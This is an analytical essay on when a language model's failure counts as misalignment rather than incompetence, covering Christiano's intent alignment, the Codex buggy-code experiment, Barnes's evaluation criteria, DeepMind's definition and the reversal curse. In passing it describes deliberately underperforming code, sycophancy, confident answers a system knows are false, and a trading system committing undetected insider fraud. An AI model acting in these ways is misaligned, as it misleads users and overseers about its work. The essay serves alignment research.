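# How Much Must a Model Know Before Its Failure Counts as Misalignment?

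## What does it mean to say that a model knew better?

Large language models fail in many ways, such as stating falsehoods, writing faulty code and agreeing with users who are wrong. People who work on AI safety commonly separate competence failures, in which the model lacked the knowledge or skill the task needed, from misalignment, in which the model had what it needed but did something other than what people wanted. The "knew better" test is one rule for telling them apart. It counts a failure as misalignment if the model had the knowledge needed to avoid it, and as a competence failure otherwise.

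Distinguishing ignorance from misalignment helps predict whether a failure will persist as models improve. More data and larger models tend to reduce ignorance, but they won't necessarily fix a model that already has the right answer and gives another one. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on its early code-writing model Codex, looks for alignment problems for this reason, aiming to find faults that would stay the same or get worse as models became more capable.

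*AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, an essay for general readers, gives the example of a military drone that shoots a child. The drone may be incapable, because it cannot aim or cannot interpret its camera footage. Or it may have learned to shoot people in hats, because every soldier in its training data wore a hat and no civilian did, and the child was wearing one. The essay counts this second case as misalignment and adds that a drone with bad aim is much safer. But whether the second drone knew better depends on whether it can tell a child from a soldier. If it can and shoots at the hat anyway, it had the knowledge to avoid the mistake. If it only ever learned to pick out hats, it lacked that knowledge, and the "knew better" test would class it with the drone that cannot aim.

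### How a language model stores and produces an answer

A model's *parameters* are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, an algorithm adjusts them whenever the model's output differs from the target output. These numbers hold whatever the model retains about Manchester nightclubs or the Python language, but they contain no entry that an engineer could look up. Developers usually follow the first round of training with *fine-tuning*, further training on a smaller body of data.

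A *prompt* is the input that a user gives the model. The model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the choice is random, the same prompt can produce different answers. Researchers therefore use *repeated sampling*, which means asking the same question many times and counting how often the model answers correctly.

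Many current models write intermediate text, called *thinking* or chain of thought, before the final answer, and this text can change the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, includes a riddle about something that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system that answered immediately gave "sugar cube". A system that first wrote out its reasoning went through a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and correctly settled on the coffee bean.

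A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information from a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes a text. Researchers can use a probe to look for signs of knowledge without relying on what the model writes.

### An aligned system can be wrong

The test comes from a definition of alignment that deliberately leaves out knowledge. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano called an AI system A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He later used the more specific name *intent alignment*, for instance in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP.

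Christiano compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what H wants. The assistant can still misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a bad side effect, or foresee it without knowing that H would mind. Christiano also allows that an aligned AI might build an unaligned one while trying to build an aligned one. These mistakes don't count against the assistant's alignment, because calling the assistant aligned is a statement about "the motives of the assistant, not about their knowledge or ability". Learning more about H would help the assistant make fewer errors and do the job better, but it would not make the assistant more aligned.

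Christiano uses an example to clarify what he means by "what H wants". A thinks that H likes apples and goes out to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Christiano calls this behaviour aligned because A was trying to do *whatever H wants* (the *de dicto* reading), even though H did not want the specific thing A was trying to do, buying apples (the *de re* reading). He thought a wider definition of alignment was defensible, but preferred the narrow one because the wider one brings in many problems that he considered less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques.

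In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) describe splitting the problem into intent and competence: first build a system that intends to do what people want, then make it good at doing so. The split is attractive because solving the first part might, they suggest, prevent the most damaging behaviour, since the system's remaining errors would be the result of mistakes rather than malice.

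The boundary between having the wrong goal and making a mistake is less sharp than the apple example suggests. Suppose a system infers a person's wishes from their behaviour, makes poor assumptions about how the two are related, and ends up pursuing something the person never wanted in any form. Read literally, Christiano's definition makes this system aligned but badly mistaken, yet it would be just as natural to say that it has the wrong goal. Christiano conceded that his definition was "extremely imprecise", and that asking whether a system is aligned may be meaningless at very low levels of ability, because a system that cannot recognise a person can hardly be for or against that person's wishes.

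### Why knowledge stands in for intent

To apply Christiano's definition to an actual failure, we have to find out what the model was trying to do. Knowing the goal that developers set in training is not enough. Christiano points out that evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet it would be wrong to say that a human has the incentive to maximise it. Asking the model is not enough either, because, as Kenton and colleagues note, we would not know whether to trust its answer. They also thought it unclear whether the systems of 2021 had intentions at all.

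Knowledge is easier to detect than intent. Researchers can rephrase a question, supply a hint, or lightly fine-tune the model, and see whether it produces the fact. These methods are called *elicitation*. Researchers can then use what they learn about the model's knowledge to infer its intent by elimination. If a model tried to do what its user wanted and failed, it must have lacked a fact, a skill, or an understanding of the request. So if researchers can show that it lacked none of these, they can conclude that it was not trying.

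The Codex researchers made this substitution openly. They quoted the definition based on intent, remarked that it was ambiguous how to apply it to a language model, and replaced it with one based on what the model is capable of. The idea has since spread in simpler forms. *Analysis of ChatGPT on Source Code* (2023) calls a system misaligned if it is able to do a task but "chooses not to", but not if it fails through incompetence. The word "chooses" reintroduces intent, even though all anyone observes is that the system has an ability and fails to use it.

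*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, defines misalignment as an AI system *knowingly* causing harm against the intent of its developer. Its example is a system that gives confident answers that stand up to human scrutiny, although the system knows they are incorrect. If the system did not know it would cause harm, the paper classes the harm as a mistake. For example, an AI running a power grid might overload a transmission line without knowing that the line needs maintenance.

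The weak step in the elimination is the claim that anyone who tries and fails must have lacked something. People often fail without lacking anything in the ordinary sense. They forget a colleague's name and remember it an hour later, or they know that a road is closed and turn into it out of habit. In these cases they had the knowledge but did not use it, and it would be odd to call that ignorance or bad faith. If language models also fail this way, showing that a model had the knowledge is not enough to show that it was aiming at something else.

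### Three things a model might know

"Knew better" also leaves open *what* the model knew, and there are at least three candidates.

The most obvious thing a model can know is the right answer, such as the capital of a country or the correct version of a line of code. Most measurements of knowledge in language models are of this kind, because a grader can check the answer against a reference.

Whether a model knows what the user wants is a separate question from whether it can produce it. Codex learned by continuing existing text, and its builders expected it to continue confused code with more confused code, however well it could write good code. To show that it knew better, we would have to show both that it could have written good code and that it could tell the user wanted good code, not a faithful continuation. Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, raises the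 same difficulty. The essay with the drone classes it as misalignment because models are perfectly capable of producing text that disagrees with the user. But the essay also explains that people rated agreeable responses more highly during training, and a model trained this way might well have learned that agreement is what users want. It would then be able to disagree but mistaken about what the user wants, much like Christiano's assistant with the apples.

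The last candidate is the model's knowledge that its own output is wrong, or at least doubtful. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) distinguishes two properties of a confidence score. The score is *calibrated* if, for example, answers given 60% confidence are right 60% of the time. It *discriminates* if it separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores give no indication of which answers are wrong.

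A model would need discrimination to know that a given answer is wrong, and the evidence that models have it is middling. Yona and colleagues find that published scores on realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85, on a standard scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. In their simulation, a model with a score of 0.71 and an initial error rate of 25% had to discard 52% of its correct answers to bring the error rate down to 5%.

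Yona and colleagues think a model may be able to tell when it is uncertain, meaning that it would probably give a conflicting answer if asked again, even if it can't tell when it is wrong. On this view, a model that states a shaky guess as plain fact has misreported its own state. They call a model's errors "honest mistakes" when it is confident and wrong, since it hasn't misreported its state.

People are often too quick to call hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) misalignment, because the model does not always know better. The drone essay calls them a misalignment problem because training rewards guessing, models can produce the sentence "I don't know", and patterns related to lying activate inside models when they hallucinate. This seems a fair description of a model that guesses while uncertain and does not admit it, but it does not fit every hallucination.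 Yona and colleagues cite work in which models made factual errors with high internal confidence, and other work in which probes for truthfulness did poorly outside the setting they were trained in. They conclude that the information needed to tell a true answer from a false one is often missing even from the model's internals. A model in that position did not know better, because it lacked both the answer and any sign that it lacked it.

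### The band at the Boardwalk

Suppose a user asks a model where the rock band Oasis played its first gig, and the model correctly names the Boardwalk, a nightclub in Manchester. The user then asks, "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" and the model names a different band.

The example comes from Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026). *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* distinguishes facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but cannot recall. *Encoding* means storing a fact in the parameters, and *recall* means producing the stored fact in answer to a question. A question is *direct* if it follows the order in which the source text gives the fact, and *reverse* if it goes the other way. If the model learned the fact from a sentence that began with Oasis and ended with the club, asking for the club is direct and asking for the band is reverse. The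 model in the example has encoded the fact but fails to recall it in reverse.

Saying that this model "partly knows" would conflate two different conditions. Suppose researchers ask two models each of the two questions eight times. Model A answers the direct question correctly four times and the reverse question correctly four times. Model B answers the direct question correctly all eight times and the reverse question never. Both models score 50% overall. Model A has *graded knowledge*, which comes in degrees, measured by how often the model answers correctly. Model B has *context-bound knowledge*, which shows under some prompts and not under others. If model A gives a wrong answer, asking again may produce the right one. Repeating the reverse question to model B doesn't help, but asking the direct question instead does. Real models can have both conditions, for instance with eight right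 answers in one direction and two in the other.

A rule for when to say "it knows" must therefore specify how often the model has to succeed and across what range of prompts and conditions. The usual definitions leave that range open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capabilities as the tasks that a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions", and defines misalignment as a propensity to *use* capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Whether model B had a capability that it failed to use depends on whether the reverse question counts as the same conditions. It is harder still to judge when a model thinks before answering. A model that first lists Manchester bands and where each started may come upon Oasis that way, and it is not obvious whether it knew the answer all along or worked it out.

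Of the three things a model might know, Model B could surely tell what the user wanted, which was the name of a band. What it knew about its error depends on how it went wrong. If it names the same wrong band eight times, it is confident, and the error is an honest mistake in the sense of Yona and colleagues. If it names a different band each time and never hedges, it had reason to doubt its answer and did not say so.

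The remaining question is whether the model knew the right answer. The case for saying it did is that the fact is in its parameters, and a small change to the question brings it out every time. Combined with the model's grasp of what the user wanted, this would make the failure misalignment. That is a strange thing to say about a missed question in a pub quiz, since it is hard to believe that the model was aiming at anything but the right band. The case against is that the user asked one particular question, and the model had no answer to that question. This sounds more sensible, but the same reasoning would excuse a model that writes secure code under one prompt and insecure code under another, which is exactly the sort of failure the Codex researchers wanted to call misalignment.

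## What do the published versions of the test count as knowing?

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the Codex paper, treats good code from one prompt as evidence that the model knew how to write better code than it produced under another. An appendix contains the definition that allows this and an experiment that applies it.

### What Codex could be made to do

The body of the paper gives only the informal version of the test, with its contrast between misaligned and incompetent systems. The appendix replaces this with conditions that an experimenter can check. A model is intent misaligned if it outputs B in a case where the user would prefer A, and

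- the model is capable of outputting A instead, and
- the model is capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

"Capable" here includes latent abilities. The researchers gave two ways to establish that a model is capable of a task X. The direct way is to get the model to do X, whether by rewording the prompt, by fine-tuning the model on much less data than it was first trained on, by "model surgery" (changing its internals), or by any other technique that draws on existing abilities without adding new ones. The indirect way is to show that the model can do another task, Y, that it could not do without also doing X.

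The definition therefore covers two of the things a model might know, the right output and what the user wants. A model meets this knowledge requirement if someone could get it to write A and to tell the two situations apart, even if it didn't use either piece of knowledge at the time and had no sign that its output was wrong.

These conditions are sufficient for misalignment but not necessary. If nobody can get good code out of a model, it may lack the ability, or nobody may have found the right prompt. So the formal definition can establish misalignment but never incompetence, even though the informal version classifies failures as one or the other.

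The definition also sets no minimum success rate. The researchers gave three sample problems on which a single attempt by their 12-billion-parameter model had a 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 chance of passing the tests. The model has some capacity to solve all three. But it solves the hardest only about once in 200 attempts, so it would be a stretch to say that it could have done better on any particular wrong attempt. The researchers concede in a footnote that the definition has "various problems and subtleties, which this margin is too small to contain".

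### The buggy-code experiment

The Codex researchers tested Codex on 158 Python problems. Each came with a short description of what a function should do, a reference solution and a set of automatic tests. For 30 of the problems, they also wrote a solution with a subtle bug. They then had Codex attempt all 158 under different prompts. Some prompts opened with three other problems and their correct solutions, some opened with three other problems and buggy solutions, and some had no examples.

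They chose bugs they expected to be common in real code, such as off-by-one errors and single-character typos, which let a program run but make it give the wrong result. One buggy function is supposed to list the planets between two given planets. It works for Jupiter and Neptune but returns nothing for Earth and Mercury, because the code assumes that the planet nearer the Sun comes first.

Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. In some prompts, the researchers added a comment telling the model to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs. This helped a little, but most of the problem remained. Even with no examples in the prompt, Codex wrote significantly worse code than it was capable of.

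The researchers concluded that Codex was misaligned. Their evidence that it could write better code came from prompts with correct examples, a different context from the one in which it failed. The definition is meant to work this way, and that seems reasonable here because the correct examples solved other problems and so did not give away the answer.

The evidence that Codex could tell what the user wanted is weaker. The researchers did not test this, but assumed that the model could easily be fine-tuned to detect the instruction to write correct code. That is probably true, but the requirement is very weak, since a simple text search can also detect whether a prompt contains a certain comment. A model could meet it without recognizing that the comment is related to the code it is about to write. The results offer somewhat better evidence. Even small bugs in the examples changed the quality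 of Codex's code, so the model must have registered some difference between good and bad examples. But this does not show that it registered which kind of code the user wanted.

The researchers mainly worried that they might have found a failure of *robustness*. If the buggy examples were unlike anything in the training data, then perhaps the model was "not in fact *capable* of outputting good code" after such prompts. The researchers thought this was unlikely to be a large factor, because Codex had learned from GitHub, a code-sharing site with plenty of poor code.

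This answers the worry that the prompts were strange, but it leaves a harder problem. If "writing good code after buggy examples" is a separate ability, then good code after good examples tells us nothing about it, and no comparison between prompts could ever show misalignment. If there is just one ability, "writing good code", then any model that gets confused by an odd prompt counts as misaligned, because it does better under a normal one. The researchers avoided both results by proposing that Codex was continuing the prompt in the style of what came before. This is plausible, and the growing gap fits it, since a larger model should be better at matching the code in front of it. But it is a claim about what the model was trying to do, and asking about capability was supposed to avoid having to settle that.

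### Knowing the answer in another context

A simpler standard came from one of the Codex researchers. Beth Barnes, in *Call for research on evaluating alignment (funding + advice available)*, a 2021 post, repeated the Codex definition and added a list of ways in which a model can be "obviously misaligned" relative to a description of its task. The main one is doing something it is not supposed to do when it has enough knowledge to avoid it. Examples include

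- producing plainly toxic text,
- giving a wrong answer instead of admitting uncertainty, where the model should know that it is uncertain,
- giving a wrong answer when "you can show it 'knows' the answer in another context", and
- doing lower-quality work than it is capable of.

A model also counts as obviously misaligned if rewording the prompt, without adding information about the task, significantly improves its work. Barnes tests for added information by asking whether the rewording would help a human. Presenting a quiz question as a sentence to complete tells a person nothing new, so if it helps the model, the model already had the ability.

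Changing the sampling settings counts too, including the *temperature*, which controls how often the software picks something other than the most probable next piece of text. If a lower temperature turns wrong answers into right ones, the model was already giving the right answer a high probability. But the developer or the user sets the temperature, and it would be odd to blame a bad setting on the model's aims. The list works better as a measure of how far a model's performance falls short of its ability than as evidence about its aims.

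The Oasis model is obviously misaligned under the clause about other contexts. It gets the reverse question wrong, but anyone can show that it knows the fact by asking the direct one.

The rule about rewording supports the opposite conclusion. The direct question contains the word "Oasis", which is the answer to the reverse question. A person who had forgotten the band would do much better after hearing its name, so moving from one question to the other is not the kind of rewording that Barnes allows as evidence. The clause about other contexts has no such restriction, and it probably should. With the restriction, the clause would still apply to a model that names the right capital city when asked plainly but repeats a wrong one that the user suggests. It would no longer apply to the Oasis model based on the direct question alone.

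The Codex definition does not settle the Oasis case. A model that can name the club when given the band may not be able to name the band when given the club, so success on the first question does not show that it can answer the second. Someone would have to find a prompt that gets the model to name the band without supplying it, such as one asking it to list Manchester bands and where each one started before it answers. If that worked, the model would be capable of the right answer, and since it could surely tell that the user wanted the right band, the definition would make it misaligned.

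Researchers cannot run this kind of check on every failure, so one proposal from the same period relied on general lists of what models could do. It listed the largest models of 2021 as probably able to tell common misconceptions from correct answers to well-known questions, but unable to supply obscure facts that appear only a few times on the internet. By that list, a missed question about a Manchester nightclub might well be a competence failure, whatever the model says about Oasis when asked directly. Human labellers would flag the cases that were clear either way and leave the rest as ambiguous, which would put upper and lower bounds on the rate of obvious misalignment.

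### Working code is not all a user wants

Readers who commented on Barnes's post found several weak points in the Codex definition. One asked what A and B stood for. If they are two particular programs, the definition requires the model to be able to write exactly program A and to tell whether the user wants exactly A or exactly B. The reader doubted that this would be very useful.

A different problem arises if A and B are properties, such as "working code" and "buggy code". Users prefer working code *all else being equal*, but they may also want code that is short, clear, elegant and free of profanity. A model might do worse on one of these to do better on another. Before calling it misaligned, we would need to know that it could have done better overall on what the user cares about, and that it understood how the user would make these tradeoffs.

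The reply accepted that the definition contains an unstated "all else being equal", but predicted that this would rarely change a verdict on the models of the time. Ideally, A would be the best answer for the user and B would be every worse answer, but narrower categories are easier to study. That prediction seems right for Codex, since users don't want an off-by-one error in exchange for more elegant code. The objector also agreed that the experiment would probably hold up.

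The reply is less convincing for a chatbot that omits a caveat from a medical answer to keep it short. The model may be able to write the caveat and may know that users value accuracy, but misjudge how long an answer this user would accept for the sake of accuracy. That is a mistake about what the user wants, much like buying apples for someone who prefers oranges.

The same reply pointed out that it is hard to show from a single example that a model can tell what the user wants. A classifier that guesses at random will sometimes be right, and anyone could present a few of its successes as understanding, so the evidence has to come from many cases.

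The Codex experiment shows that buggy examples produced extra failures, but we can't tell from it whether a given broken program was one of them or whether Codex would have got it wrong anyway. In the researchers' main tests, the 12-billion-parameter model solved only 28.8% of the problems with a single attempt, so it would have failed many of them whatever code preceded them. So even if we fully accept the definition, we can apply the label "misaligned" only to the model's overall behaviour, not to each bug.

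### Inferring a skill from a harder task

Another objection concerned the indirect way of establishing capability, which infers that a model can do X from the fact that it can do Y. We cannot tell from the outside that the model had to do X to do Y. At most we can tell that it did something whose result logically implies the result of X.

A model that always gives the right total for a restaurant bill with a 20% tax may never work out the tax itself. It could multiply the price by 1.2 instead of calculating the tax and adding it to the price.

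The price and the total together imply the tax, but concluding that the model can therefore state the tax assumes *logical omniscience*, the idealisation that anyone who knows some facts also knows everything that follows from them. A model that can recite the rules of chess does not know whether White can force a win, even though the rules settle it. If we assumed logical omniscience, almost any error in mathematics would count as a case of knowing better.

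Barnes agreed that the inference needs some assumptions about the model's internals, but hoped that knowing something that implies X would often be close enough to knowing X "for our purposes", since the model might well arrive at X with a moment's thought or a little more training. That is true of the restaurant bill, where the missing step is a single subtraction, but not of the chess question, where no one can work out the missing steps.

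The objector then wondered whether the indirect method was needed. If a model handles X as a separate step, a good prompt or some light fine-tuning should elicit X, so the direct method would be enough. Barnes thought there might be exceptions. The part of a model that solves X might be connected to the part that makes plans but not to the part that produces output, much as people can act on knowledge they cannot put into words.

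Such a case would be worrying, but it would not fit the Codex definition, which requires that the model be capable of outputting A. As the objector noted, doing arithmetic is different from *outputting* arithmetic, so a step that the model performs internally but cannot report does not meet that requirement. The objector also pointed out that failed attempts to get X out of a model are some evidence that the model cannot do X. Both points seem logically correct to me, and they mean that the indirect method can provide evidence of capability but rarely proof.

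### How much fine-tuning is too much?

The direct method also has a problem. Fine-tuning can bring out an ability the model already has or teach it a new one, and the definition only works if we can tell which happened.

A commenter asked whether fine-tuning a model on some task and comparing its accuracy before and after would count as measuring misalignment. The reply was that it sometimes would, and gave the example of a model that learns to add three-digit numbers, which requires adding single digits. If the training was so light that it only revealed what the model already knew, and the model then got better at adding single digits, the original model must have been misaligned, because it could have added them better all along. But according to the reply, there was no precise definition of "light enough" fine-tuning, and a clearer criterion would be good to have.

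In a stranger variant of the example, suppose training makes the model better at three-digit sums, which shows that it has become better at adding single digits, but no better at adding single digits when asked directly. By the definition, the *fine-tuned* model is now misaligned. According to the reply, some version of this should happen by default, because a model trained on one type of task may overfit, becoming good at only that type of task. Overfitting of this kind doesn't seem to resemble a wrong aim.

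*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* says that fine-tuning should use much less data than the original training, but even that smaller amount could teach a model things it did not know. Codex trained on 100 billion *tokens*, the short pieces into which software divides text. One per cent of that is a billion tokens, or several thousand books, from which a model could learn a great deal. A single sentence can be too much when researchers are testing whether a model knows a fact, since a sentence saying that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk could teach the model that fact.

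When testing for facts, researchers can at least keep the answer out of the fine-tuning data. They could fine-tune the model on reverse questions about other bands and clubs, then ask about the Boardwalk. If the model now names Oasis, it did not learn the name from the fine-tuning. But it may have learned a new way of getting from a club to a band, and the reverse question was supposed to test whether it already had that ability.

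The precaution is weaker for skills, because examples of a skill also teach it. A model that sees a few hundred worked sums may pick up a method of addition that applies to every other sum. One check is to give the same training to a second model that is known to lack the skill. If the second model stays bad at addition while the first improves quickly, the first probably had something to build on, but that could be anything from the whole skill to a familiarity with numbers that makes the skill easy to learn.

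The same difficulty affects attempts to check whether a model can tell what users want. One proposal was to fine-tune a model on a small set of labels marking whether an output met the user's intent, then count how often the model produces outputs that it would classify as failures. This would improve on the Codex experiment, which relied on the assumption that the model could tell. But the labels also contain information about what users want, and if the model learned this information from them, it did not know it when it made its earlier mistakes.

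### Reasons anywhere in the system

Google DeepMind's version does not depend on eliciting the right output from the model. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that "knowingly" in their brief definition relies on a "very expansive notion of what it means to know something". Under their fuller definition, behaviour is misaligned if the system's outputs cause harm for *intrinsic reasons* that its designers would not endorse.

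An *intrinsic* reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system, its training process, or both. The model does not have to be able to put the factor into words. If researchers could train a probe to read it from the model's activations, it counts as something the system "knows", though whether information that only a probe can find should be called knowledge is a separate dispute. An *extrinsic* reason lies in the outside world. For example, if an AI system jokes about death to someone at a funeral, and nobody has told it about the funeral, the harm is a mistake.

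This includes many cases that the ordinary meaning of "knowingly" would exclude. One of the paper's examples is a system that trades on the stock market. In training, it is rewarded for making money and penalised for being caught at insider trading, so fraud that nobody notices goes unpunished. The system might come to "honestly believe" that its trades are legitimate, perhaps by forgetting the fraudulent step. It would still be misaligned, because its behaviour results from the rewards it received.

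Sycophancy is misaligned for a similar reason, since it can come from the ratings a model received in training. This holds even if the model believes that users want agreement, a belief that would make it aligned on Christiano's definition. The drone that learned to shoot at hats also counts as misaligned under this definition, even if it never learned to tell a child from a soldier, because the rule about hats is inside the drone.

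In cases like these, the system "knows" the factor behind its output but need not know that the output is harmful. Shah and colleagues give the example of software that rejects loan applications from minority groups more often than others. If a probe can read an applicant's group from the software's activations, and this information influences the decision, then the software has information about the applicant's group. It may have no information about whether its developers would object to using it that way. The brief definition suggests that the system is aware of doing harm, but the fuller one requires only that the cause of the harm be somewhere in the system or its training.

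Such a broad definition makes sense for Shah and colleagues' strategy of *informed oversight*, in which an overseer who knows everything the system knew, and who endorses only the outputs that deserve it, can rule out misalignment. For that purpose, a hidden bias matters as much as a deliberate plan. People's unconscious biases can likewise affect their decisions even when they can't describe them. Shah and colleagues also group risks by what would reduce them. One looks for misalignment by examining the model, but prevents mistakes by looking at where people are using it, giving it the information it lacks, or making it more capable.

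The definition is harder to use to decide whether a model knew better. Shah and colleagues' example of a mistake is an AI system that took a sarcastic remark as serious advice and suggested adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick. Unlike the funeral, which was hidden in the outside world, the sarcasm was in the text the system was using. If a probe could pick out sarcastic remarks from the system's activations, then the system "knew" the advice was a joke, and suggesting glue would seem to be a case of misalignment. We couldn't tell from the answer alone whether it was misalignment or a mistake.

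The reference to the training process causes more trouble. Suppose no probe could find any trace of the sarcasm because the system had never learned to recognise it. The failure would then come from a gap in its training. If such a gap counts as an intrinsic reason, nearly every competence failure becomes misalignment, since a model's ignorance usually comes from gaps in training. Shah and colleagues clearly do not want this, because they attribute mistakes to a lack of capabilities or information. They may be distinguishing training that rewards the wrong behaviour from training that leaves something out. That distinction would be sensible, but it would depend on the kind of training rather than on what the model knows.

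The line would matter for errors like the one about Oasis when the stakes are higher. Imagine a model that lists liver damage when asked about a certain drug's side effects, but leaves the drug out when asked which of a patient's medicines could be damaging the liver. This omission is harmful, and its cause may be the order in which the training text stated the fact. The definition of an intrinsic reason, read literally, covers this cause, which would make the failure misalignment. Yet the obvious remedy is to make the system more capable, which is what Shah and colleagues recommend for mistakes.

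## Why can a model use a fact in one form and fail in another?

The missed drug in the liver example would be a case of the *reversal curse*. Berglund, Tong and colleagues named this failure in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They found that language models of the time that learned "A is B" from their training text did not learn from that to answer questions that start from B.

Outsiders rarely know in what order a real fact appeared in a model's training data, so Berglund and colleagues invented celebrities to test this, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on 30 facts that put the name first and 30 that put the description first. Each fact came in 30 wordings that all kept its order. They then tested the model on every fact in both directions, using wordings that were not in the fine-tuning data.

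| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% correct | 0.1% correct |
| Name, then description | 50.0% correct | 0.0% correct |

The 50% is lower than the 96.7% partly because a description is harder than a name to reproduce word for word.

A model can also give the right answer a slightly raised probability without ever ranking it first. Berglund and colleagues tested for this by comparing the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the same data. They found no significant difference in 12 training runs across four model sizes. Asking the reverse question many times would not have helped, so this is a clear case of context-bound knowledge.

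The effect is weaker for real people. GPT-4 could name the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities 79% of the time, which gave Berglund and colleagues 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it each parent and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though they counted one right answer in ten attempts as a success. It could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son, probably because people write about Tom Cruise's mother far more often than about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Berglund and colleagues called this evidence tentative because they could not inspect the training data and because OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing personal information. But older models without such training showed the same gap.

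These failures do not happen when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 a statement in one order and asked for it in the other, after three worked examples. All four sizes of the model scored 100%, apart from one score of 96.67% for the smallest. So the models could reverse a statement in the prompt, but not a fact stored in their parameters.

### What one sentence changes

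Suppose the training text contains the sentence "Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk." The model predicts each word from the words before it, and training adjusts the model to make the actual word more probable.

When the model predicts the last word, it has already read "Oasis", so the adjustment makes "Boardwalk" more probable after "Oasis". The model also had to predict "Oasis", but at the start of the sentence, before it had seen the name of the club, so that adjustment only makes "Oasis" a more likely way to begin a sentence. The model never had to predict the band from the club, as the reverse question requires.

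The adjustment could in principle still help with the reverse question. Berglund and colleagues suggest that it adds something about the Boardwalk to the model's representation of Oasis. It would make sense for it to add something about Oasis to the representation of the Boardwalk too. But they call the adjustment "myopic" because it depends only on the current prediction, not on questions someone may ask later.

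Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, proved a version of this for a very small model with a single layer. Its knowledge amounts to a grid of numbers, W, with a column for every word it can read and a row for every word it can produce. Given a subject s and a relation r, the score of a possible answer y is

score(y) = ½ W[y, s] + ½ W[y, r].

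Training on the sentence about Oasis raises W[Boardwalk, Oasis], but the reverse question depends on a different cell, W[Oasis, Boardwalk]. Ma and colleagues showed that after training in one direction only, this cell is no higher than the cells for the other bands in the same column. The relation can favour bands over clubs, but it favours all bands equally, so the bands tie. Berglund and colleagues saw the same result in the much larger GPT-3.

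### Word order or meaning?

A model might also fail to reverse a fact because it has not learned that "father of" and "son of" describe the same relation in opposite directions. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separated this explanation from one based on word order by training small models from scratch on invented families.

Suppose a model has read that Paul is the father of Mark, but has never read that Mark is the son of Paul. The question "Who is the son of Paul?" requires the inverse relation, but it runs in the same order as the text, from Paul to Mark. The question "Who is the father of Mark?" is worded more like the text, but it runs backwards, from Mark to Paul. The models' peak accuracy was more than 95% on the first kind of question and about 50% on the second.

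Models did about as badly on reverse questions about friends as on those about fathers and sons, even though friendship has no inverse word to learn, since if A is a friend of B, then B is a friend of A. For facts about people's jobs, the gap between the two directions almost disappeared when Zhu and colleagues included some sentences that put the person first and some that put the job first.

This is good evidence that word order was the main problem in these models. It made the task harder but not impossible, since 50% is far above the near-zero scores for the invented celebrities. But Zhu and colleagues built their text from a few templates and did not compare the two directions in a model trained on ordinary text.

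Earlier work had already suggested that the failure comes from how models learn. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which learned partly by filling gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversal test, while Llama, an ordinary next-word model, scored 0%.

### One stored fact or two

Gap-filling helps because it can train the model to recall a fact in reverse. If the algorithm hides "Oasis" in the example sentence and shows the model the rest, the model has to predict the band from the club. Researchers disagree about what the model has stored once it can answer in both directions.

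In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) think that a model stores the two orders of a fact as separate entries. They trained models on invented facts. Most appeared in both orders, to teach the models that such facts are reversible, but the test facts appeared in only one. Models trained to predict the next word still scored near 0% when tested on those facts in the opposite order. Models trained only to fill in hidden words scored 100% on the simplest set of facts, 86.4% on invented celebrities and 60.2% on sentences about nonsense words. A next-word model that first read a copy of each passage with words hidden scored 99.5%, 45.0% and 16.7% on the same sets. All of these scores fell to 0% if the researchers never hid the name that the reverse question would ask for.

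They then compared the models' internal activations at the moment of answering. The activations for a fact and for its reverse were far apart, and they did not differ in a consistent way. A probe could not distinguish the difference between these activations from the difference between the activations for that fact and for certain other facts. This suggests that the models had not stored a single fact that they could use in either direction, though the probe could only detect simple, linear patterns.

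In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) stress what the two directions share. Masked diffusion models write text by filling in gaps in any order. In the one-layer version that Jeon and colleagues analysed, one number, Y, measures how strongly "Boardwalk" supports the answer "Oasis", wherever "Boardwalk" appears in the sentence. A second number, α, depends on position and scales that support, so the contribution to the score is α × Y. Training on "[gap] played its first gig at the Boardwalk" raises Y, and the model can then use the same Y to answer a question with the gap at the end.

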